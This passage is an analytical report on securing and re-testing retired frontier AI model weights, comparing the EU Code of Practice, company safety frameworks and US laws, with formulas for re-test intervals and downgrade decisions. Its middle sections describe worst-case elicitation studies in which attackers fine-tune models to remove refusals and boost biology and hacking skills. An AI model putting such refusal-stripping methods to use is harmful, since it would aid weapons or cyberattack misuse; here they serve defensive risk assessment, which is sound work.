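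This is close to what the evidence on post-training enhancements supports. The Code also requires evaluators to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about, including by fine-tuning the model where appropriate. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how many years of improvement it should cover.

If later methods doubled a model's effective compute each year, a developer that retested every six months would need a margin of about 1.4 times to cover those gains. If it stopped testing at retirement and kept the weights for four more years, it would need a margin of 16 times. A margin that was reasonable for a model in service could therefore be far too small for the same model in an archive.

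Measure 4.2 also omits storage. It covers decisions to develop a model, make it available or use it, so a developer doesn't need to make a new decision under that measure just to keep the file. The margin still matters for stored weights because Commitment 6 requires the risk of theft to be acceptable by the same standard. But the Code sets no date for developers to check whether the old margin is still large enough.

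### Which duties end at retirement?

Under the Code, post-market monitoring runs from a model's release until its retirement from the market. During that time, a signatory must look for new information about what the model can do and give some independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. That version is the most useful for estimating what someone who stole the weights could do. The access requirement ends at retirement, when outside researchers may also lose ordinary access to the model.

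Signatories also have to send the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report at least every six months, but only for a company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one is due in less than a month.

A separate part of Measure 7.6, which matters more for archives, requires a signatory to update a report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power for answering questions, and better evaluation methods. This duty has no stated end. If researchers published a technique that made an archived model much better at designing viruses, the developer would have a strong reason to revise the report.

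| Duty under the Code | After retirement |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Continues until publication or secure deletion, unless the model is exempt |
| Monitor the model and give evaluators access | Ends |
| Update the report every six months | Ends |
| Update the report when new evidence undermines it | No stated end |
| Report a theft of weights to the AI Office | Appears to continue; the deadline is five days after the company learns of it |
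| Keep a description of the model's architecture and evaluations | Continues until at least ten years after release |

How much testing a retired model needs depends partly on the phrase "entire model lifecycle", and the glossary doesn't define when a lifecycle ends. Signatories have to assess risks continuously throughout the lifecycle, with brief evaluations at chosen points. These points can be set by time, so a developer could evaluate an archived model once a year.

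The stronger argument is that it ends when the weights are published or deleted, although a developer could argue that it ends at retirement, because monitoring does. Commitment 6 uses the same phrase for a duty that lasts until publication or deletion, and reporting serious incidents would make little sense if a theft from the archive didn't count. Even on this reading, each company chooses when to run its brief evaluations, so it could keep a model for years without testing it and claim that no suitable occasion had arisen.

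The company also has to review its overall safety framework at least once a year. The review covers how it develops, sells and uses models, so the company could easily overlook a model in storage. A careful developer could use the original Model Report to close this gap. The report has to list foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and one could be that two years have passed since the last full test, or that a new method has greatly improved a similar model. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report under Measure 7.6.

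### What changed in August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. For retired models, requests for information are more useful than recalls, which achieve nothing once a model is off the market. The AI Office could ask where copies of a retired model are, what protects them and why the developer considers any of them exempt.

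The EU rules become enforceable later, in 2027, for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and o3 are in this group, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already retired the first three from their own services. It is unclear whether a company must bring a model into compliance if it withdrew the model before 2027. The duty to protect weights until deletion suggests that it must, but a company could argue that the model was no longer on the market when enforcement began.

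Claude Opus 4.1 avoids that problem by a few days. Anthropic released it on August 5, 2025, just after the rules took effect, and retired it on August 5, 2026, just after enforcement began. The duty to monitor the model ends once no cloud partner offers it in Europe either, but the duty to protect its weights continues unless an open model is better.

At least one open model is probably better than Opus 4.1 overall, since by April 2026 an open model had overtaken GPT-5, which was released the same week as Opus 4.1. Biology is harder to judge because of possible filtering. If "inferior" refers to overall capability, Anthropic could probably treat Opus 4.1 as exempt within a year of its release. If it refers to each dangerous capability, Anthropic would first have to compare the models' knowledge of biology.

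Open models often catch up with a closed model before it is retired, so the looser reading of "inferior" would end the EU's duty to protect most models' weights before they were archived. The meaning of "inferior" therefore matters more for archives than the rule that protection lasts until deletion.

### Anthropic's older policy covered storage

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the same conditions whether the company wanted to "deploy or store" a model. The company therefore had to justify even keeping the weights, which Measure 4.2 of the EU Code does not require.

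The policy also recognized that a model could become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Anthropic would run preliminary checks on new and existing models "as needed". A full assessment followed if a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo such an assessment, which could happen in two ways:

1. Its effective compute was at least four times higher in areas relevant to the risks.
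2. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it could not measure the improvements themselves. The interval was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened it because testing that often left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

"Existing models" can reasonably include archived ones, but the policy didn't explicitly require testing each stored model every six months. Such tests would often have been unnecessary, because an older model was probably safe if a newer and generally stronger one had just passed a full assessment with the latest methods. This reasoning fails once the newest model crosses a danger threshold, because its result no longer shows that older models are below that threshold. It also fails for an old model with an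 unusual strength.

In a full assessment, Anthropic had to assume that someone might steal the weights. It would therefore test versions without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts. It also left a safety margin in case someone stole the model "in the months following testing" and improved it past a threshold.

The headroom covered only methods available to a moderately resourced group, excluding those that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. It also covered a period of only months, while weights can stay in an archive for decades. Anthropic acknowledged that future gains were very difficult to estimate.

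An earlier version of the policy used a fixed sixfold buffer. If enhancements doubled a model's effective compute every year, that buffer would last about 2.6 years (log 6 ÷ log 2). Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because it considered the science too immature for a precise one. That was a fair reason, but without a number, outsiders can't tell when a stored model's headroom has run out.

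### Anthropic's Risk Reports leave out retired models

Anthropic replaced these rules in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current one, contains neither the six-month trigger nor the headroom for theft. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to cover two groups of models as they stand on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication:

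- All models that Anthropic has publicly deployed.
- Models in use inside the company, if they could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

A retired model that nobody can use belongs to neither group. Anthropic may voluntarily include other models but has not committed to doing so. Loading an archived model for an internal experiment wouldn't normally bring it into a report either, because an old model is unlikely to pose greater risks than the newest ones.

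The reports should cover Claude Opus 3 because paying subscribers can still use it, even though it is officially retired. Claude Opus 4 is more capable and was retired later, but the reports don't have to cover it once it is no longer available to the public. This is backwards as a protection against theft, since the stronger model would usually be more useful to a thief.

Other parts of version 3.4 still deal with theft. The plan to maintain ASL-3 protections isn't limited to models in service. The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that stolen weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it suggests security at roughly RAND's SL4 level. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

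Anthropic's treatment of open models also differs from the EU's. Its threshold for new biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts a team would otherwise need. The policy suggests imagining a world where only the best AI models of 2023 are available. A stored model measured against that fixed baseline doesn't drop below the threshold just because an open model has caught up with it.

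Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the policy requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant. The EU exemption requires neither step. A developer that wanted to lower an archived model's protection could sensibly adopt both, even though Anthropic wrote them for models covered by its Risk Reports.

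### Other companies' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Retirement doesn't lower a model's rating, so the same security should logically apply to its stored weights. But the framework has no separate rule for storage after retirement and no schedule for retesting old models.

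OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the level of risk has changed, and then publicly announce the adjustment. This is a more cautious response to other companies' models than the EU's automatic exemption, although OpenAI designed this provision for new releases.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in September 2025, defines critical levels for several dangerous capabilities and recommends security based on RAND's scale. This approach fits an archive fairly well, because a model keeps its capabilities after customers lose access to it. But like OpenAI's framework, it doesn't specify what happens to security when a model is retired. If a model was below a critical level when last tested, better elicitation could later bring it above that level without anyone at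 the company noticing.

### American laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing the US has to a rule on archived model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk to include serious harm from a developer's storage of a frontier model, as well as from its development, use or deployment. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers.

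California's SB 53 requires each company it covers to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights". The phrase should include archived weights, because a commercial model's weights normally remain unreleased even when millions of people have used the model. But the law doesn't prescribe a level of security, so a developer that promised strong protection only for models in service could leave its archive with much less. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so the gaps in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't show how it meets this requirement.

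SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and GPT-5 used less than this and Grok 4 used more. The total includes fine-tuning by the developer but not improvements made by a thief. Many models now being archived may therefore never have been subject to the law, though a growing share of newer ones will be.

SB 53's reporting rule is narrower than Europe's. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, while the EU Code requires signatories to report the theft itself. This matters for an archive because months could pass between the theft and any harm, and a warning is most useful during that time.

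New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident, which is less likely when it involves old copies of weights that nobody monitors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. No American law now requires anyone to inspect archives of stored weights, but auditors could check them if those standards require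 a complete register.

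## How should a developer re-test stored models and change their protection?

Rules and company policies leave most decisions about an archived model to its developer, including when to re-test it and when to change its protection. A useful re-test measures what a capable thief could do with the weights today, and how much of that they could already do with a model anyone can download.

### What a full re-test involves

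OpenAI did something close to this in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Publishing weights raises the same question as having them stolen, because in both cases strangers can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

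They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. For biology, it learned to browse the web while reasoning and practiced on material that included laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors. For hacking, it practiced on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

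The biology scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because the model no longer refused and could browse. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking scores barely rose. On professional-level challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused the hacking tasks, and it usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. A single average across both fields would have hidden this difference.

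A developer could adapt the procedure to an archived model like this:

1. Choose the versions a thief would want, usually the released model and the base model.
2. Build a current scaffold for each version and connect current tools.
3. Remove the refusals, then fine-tune separately for each dangerous field.
4. Record the scores at several levels of spending.
5. Put the best open-weight models through the same process and compare the results field by field.

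The developer should take particular care with the scaffold when re-testing an old model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of agents that repair security flaws, found that a scaffold built for one model does not necessarily work for another, and that each model gains most from its own. A model from 2024 could therefore do badly in a scaffold from 2028 just because the scaffold doesn't suit it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the broader point that a capability score without a description of the elicitation tells you only about one test setup. The developer should store the scaffold, prompts and budget with every score so that the next team can see what changed.

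Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that testers have no clear point at which to stop fine-tuning, because they can always find some way to improve a model further. The cautious choice would be to try harder than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably excessive.

Recent work by small groups gives a better idea of what a thief with limited resources could do. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven trained three open-weight checkpoints for hacking. The checkpoints' success rate rose by about 24% on average on CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, and by about 10% on capture-the-flag challenges. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used only 1,700 tasks to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. It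 improved significantly on coding tests released after they had collected the training data, and in two scaffolds it had never used in training. These results don't contradict OpenAI's finding about hacking, because the models and tests differ, but they are a good reason not to assume in 2028 that fine-tuning still adds as little as it did to gpt-oss.

Thieves also decide how long to train. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines defenses against malicious fine-tuning, therefore tracks harmfulness as the number of training steps grows instead of reporting one stopping point. If an archived model's harmfulness score is still rising when the testers' budget runs out, its safety margin is smaller than the final score suggests. Testers also have to record that budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers'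 resources, and suggested adding specifics such as the compute used for fine-tuning.

The developer needs scores for a single attempt as well as for hundreds, because repeated attempts are practical in some attacks and not in others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts in private, but someone attacking a live network would probably be noticed long before the last one.

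The comparison with open models is the easiest step to get wrong. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do. For an archive, this error would be relatively safe, because it makes the stored model look more useful to a thief than it is. It is more dangerous to compare a stored model's scores from 2025 with those of an open model tested using the tools of 2028, because the older scores could understate what the stored model can do with newer tools. If the developer can afford to test only one model thoroughly, it should test the stored one.

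### The cost and risk of opening the archive

A proper test takes time, and the EU's *Code of Practice* describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late under its old three-month schedule, and some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as choosing the best of several answers.

Frequent tests are expensive. If each full re-test cost $1 million, a developer would spend $20 million a year to test twenty archived models annually. It makes more sense to test the strongest stored model in each dangerous field first, and the others only if that one comes close to a danger threshold.

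Testing also exposes the weights. Asking an old model questions may require only one guarded computer, but fine-tuning a large model requires a cluster. Loading a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights takes at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining all the weights with common methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which requires at least 200 of these processors. The developer has to isolate these machines for weeks and let more people near them.

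The test produces a copy of the model that has been trained on harmful tasks and no longer refuses requests, which makes it more dangerous than the stored original. OpenAI published gpt-oss but not the versions it had trained for harm. An archive's owner should encrypt such a copy with a separate key and destroy that key once the results are final.

Suppose the archive has a 0.1% chance of theft each year and every re-test adds 0.2 percentage points. Annual tests would triple the risk. If a theft would do $200 million of harm, each test would add $400,000 in expected harm, on top of its direct cost. A test is worth running only if its result could change what the developer does. A model that already has the strongest available protection, and that nobody plans to move, needs few tests.

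### Cheaper tests to try first

When a new training method appears, the developer can first try it on an open-weight model of similar size and age. If that model hardly improves, the developer can leave the stored weights in the archive. This test doesn't expose the stored weights, and outsiders can repeat it.

The stand-in must have been trained on similar material. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half. Yet after the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss and the closed model o4-mini did about equally well in biology, as they did on general tests, so general ability was a good guide in that case. But stricter filtering, as in *Deep Ignorance*, can leave large gaps in a model's knowledge, so an open model trained on heavily filtered data would be a poor stand-in for an unfiltered archived one. A smaller model from the same family may have more similar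 training data, though larger models often gain more from new methods.

Another shortcut is to test the model on harmless questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones in the same field. A model that answers 10% of dangerous questions and gets 70% of the harmless ones right scores 0.07. For stolen weights, the developer should set willingness to 100%, because a thief can remove the refusals. This raises the score to 0.70. The estimate will be too high if the model is worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones, and too low if it knows something unusually dangerous.

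Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a light check of a model's origin, size and benchmark scores to decide whether it needs a full assessment. Google may also run this check on models that are no longer at the frontier. It would suit an archive well, although Google doesn't commit to a schedule for checking stored models.

A reassuring result from a limited test can justify postponing a full one, but not lowering protection. The developer should record which stand-in each decision relied on. Under the *Code of Practice*, a company may treat a new model as safe because it resembles an older safe model. If the older model later no longer counts as safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or fully assess the new one. The developer could apply the same rule to archived models whose stand-in turned out to be misleading.

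### How long does a test result last?

The calculation of when a stored model crosses a danger line also gives the longest safe interval between tests, T. If M is the safety margin, measured as a factor of effective compute, and g is the yearly gain from better methods, the model uses up its margin when gᵀ = M, so:

T = log M ÷ log g

| Safety margin | Gains of 1.5 times a year | 2 times | 4 times |
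|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 4 times | 3.4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 8 times | 5.1 years | 3 years | 18 months |

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, applied the same logic to new models. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning while it was still more than one of those intervals away from a dangerous level. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't confidently predict the sixfold buffer in its policy.

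A cautious developer should shorten the interval for two reasons. The test may have missed some of the model's ability, and a new test and stronger protection both take time. If e is the possible error in the measurement and r is the time needed to respond, then:

T = log (M ÷ e) ÷ log g − r

With a fourfold margin and yearly doubling, allowing for a possible error of 1.5 times and three months to respond shortens the interval between tests from two years to about 14 months. With a twofold margin, the interval falls from a year to about two months. When the margin is this small, the developer should stop scheduling tests and strengthen the protection.

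Repeated tests also help to measure g. If a model's margin falls from 8 to 5 in a year, the gain was 1.6 times. A single figure like this is very noisy, but even noisy measurements of real archived models would be useful, because Eli and Joel could not derive a reliable rate from published results. Anthropic's 2025 policy required informal forecasts of how much a model's scores would improve before the next full test. Comparing these forecasts with later results would show whether a developer's estimate of g was accurate.

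A more serious limitation of the formula is that it only helps the developer decide when to strengthen protection against future theft. Someone who steals a copy a month after a reassuring test can keep improving it for years, and later tests or stronger protection won't affect that copy. So the protection a model needs today depends partly on what it could do in the future.

### Reasons to test early

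Gains don't arrive smoothly. Reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute on some tests, by Epoch AI's estimate. A jump of that size would use up a fourfold margin at once, while a schedule based on yearly doubling would allow two years. The developer therefore needs triggers as well as dates:

- A new training method greatly improves a similar open model.
- Another company's private scaffold or training method leaks.
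- An incident with a similar model reveals an ability that earlier tests missed.
- The developer discovers that its last test left out an effective technique.
- Someone tries to break into the archive or opens a decoy. In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders.
- Companies stop releasing strong open models, so a stored model's lead no longer shrinks.

A general speed-up is also a reason to test sooner. If methods improve twice as fast, a yearly gain of 2 becomes 4 and every interval in the table halves. METR found that Anthropic's new models were improving about twice as fast. This doesn't establish that methods for old models are speeding up too, but it makes a two-year interval hard to defend. Google's 2026 framework says the company may test more often if the pace of progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

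When a trigger occurs, the developer should usually strengthen protection first and test afterwards. If the test is reassuring, the developer can easily reverse the change. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

### What a downgrade would cost

Downgrading means moving stored weights to a lower level of protection. It saves money, and it makes theft more likely. On expected costs alone, it is worthwhile if:

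yearly saving > (new yearly theft risk − old yearly theft risk) × harm from a theft

The estimate of harm has to include all the harm that a copy stolen this year would add in later years, beyond what attackers could do with open models.

Suppose downgrading a stored model's protection saves $1 million a year and raises the yearly risk of theft from 0.1% to 2%. If a theft would add $200 million of harm, the extra expected loss is 0.019 × $200 million, or $3.8 million a year, and the developer should keep the protection. If a theft would add $20 million, the extra loss is $0.38 million a year and the developer may downgrade. The saving equals the extra expected loss when a theft would add about $53 million of harm.

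That break-even point moves a long way if the estimate of theft risk is wrong.

| Yearly theft risk after the downgrade | Harm at which the downgrade stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | $250 million |
| 2% | $53 million |
| 10% | $10 million |

Nobody can reliably measure the probability of theft at each level of protection, because known thefts of weights are rare. A developer that can't tell whether the lower level carries a 0.5% or a 10% risk should downgrade only if it looks worthwhile at 10%.

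Uncertainty about harm has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a theft would do $5 million of harm and a 10% chance that it would do $1 billion. The most likely figure strongly favors a downgrade, but the average harm is $104.5 million, so downgrading would add about $2 million a year in expected losses. A perfect test would let the developer downgrade only in the $5 million case, which would be worth an average of about $0.8 million a year. A test costing $1 million would therefore take more than a year to pay for itself, even ignoring the risk that testing would expose the weights.

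The timing of the harm matters too. Suppose a thief could do $5 million of harm with the model this year, $15 million next year and $60 million in the third year, when better tools make a new attack possible. Suppose also that after the third year, an open model can do everything the stored one can.

| Theft at the start of | Harm from then on | Extra expected loss from lower protection that year | Decision |
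|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $80 million | $1.5 million | Keep protection |
| Year 2 | $75 million | $1.4 million | Keep protection |
| Year 3 | $60 million | $1.1 million | Keep protection |
| Year 4 | None | None | Lower it |

A developer that counted only the first year's $5 million would expect an extra loss of less than $100,000 and would lower the protection immediately. The model would then be easiest to steal before it became most dangerous.

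An estimated saving of $1 million for one model is probably too high. In an offline archive, twenty encrypted models can share the same room, staff and key holders, so moving one elsewhere saves very little. The main benefit of lower protection is that researchers can use an old model more easily, and the developer should count this alongside any money saved. Moving a whole group of models would save more, but one break-in could then expose them all.

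### When to raise protection and when to lower it

A developer can put a model back under stronger protection, but it can't recall a stolen copy and may not know that one exists. Raising protection therefore needs much less evidence than lowering it. Raising protection is justified when a test can't rule out that the model has crossed a danger threshold, when attackers become able to defeat the existing defenses, or when the model is still more capable than open models and they stop catching up.

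Before lowering protection, the developer should be able to show that:

- In every dangerous field, an open model did better under the same methods, by more than the possible error.
- The comparison used private tests and covered every version in storage.
- A second comparison some months later gave the same result.
- The stored model has no unusual knowledge that would help someone using a newer model.
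- The expected saving exceeds the expected loss even on pessimistic assumptions.

Google's current framework is looser. Google may lower its recommended security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of other publicly available models with weaker security. Read literally, that could include a rival's closed model. An attacker would still have to steal the rival's weights, so weaker protection at Google would give thieves a second target. Google does say that its recommended levels work only if the whole field adopts them. For an archive, though, the comparison should include only models whose weights are already public.

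"Meaningfully different" also allows small steps. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if none is a clear advance on the last. Stolen models could have the same effect if thieves publish them. If ten developers each lowered protection for a model 5% better than the best public one at the time, and the ten models leaked one after another, the best public model would end up 63% better. It would be safer to require that the stored model be no better than the best public one.

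The developer should make the downgrade easy to reverse. It can drop one security level at a time, use a new encryption key and keep a list of everyone who gains access. But to restore the stronger protection later, it would have to remove every copy made in the meantime, and it can't be sure of finding them all.

### Four rules compared

A developer might prefer a simple rule to a new calculation each year. The table applies four rules to the example above over five years, adding the extra cost of strong protection to the expected harm from theft. Deletion would also forfeit the weights' value to researchers and others, an assumed $1.5 million a year. In the last column, open models never catch up, and the stolen model can do $60 million of harm in the fourth and fifth years as well.

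| Rule | Cost if open models catch up after three years | Cost if they don't catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Never lower protection | $5.2 million | $5.8 million |
| Lower it after two years | $3.4 million | $9.6 million |
| Lower it when open models are stronger in every dangerous field | $3.2 million | $5.8 million |
| Delete the weights now | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

A rule of never lowering protection requires no judgment about open models and prevents managers from weakening protection to cut costs. It wastes money protecting models that no thief needs, but it is a good default where strong offline storage adds little cost.

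A fixed date is easy to plan for and audit, but it doesn't depend on what the stored model can do or what attackers can download. In the table, it works tolerably well if open models keep improving and very badly if they don't. In the earlier example, only the stored model could carry out the attack between 1.6 and 2.5 years after retirement, and a two-year date would fall within that period. Fixed dates are better used for scheduling reviews.

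Waiting until open models are stronger in every dangerous field follows marginal risk most closely, and it has the lowest cost in the table or ties for it. But that result depends on the developer knowing when open models have become stronger. The comparison covers only dangers that someone thought to test, and it can miss facts in the old model that would help a thief who also has a newer one. As with the EU exemption, the rule shouldn't require a single open model to be stronger in every field.

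Deletion removes the risk from the deleted copies, but it is the only one of the four choices the developer can't reverse. It looks expensive here because of the value assumed for the weights. If they were worth less than about $1.15 million a year, deletion would be the cheapest choice in the last column, where open models never catch up.
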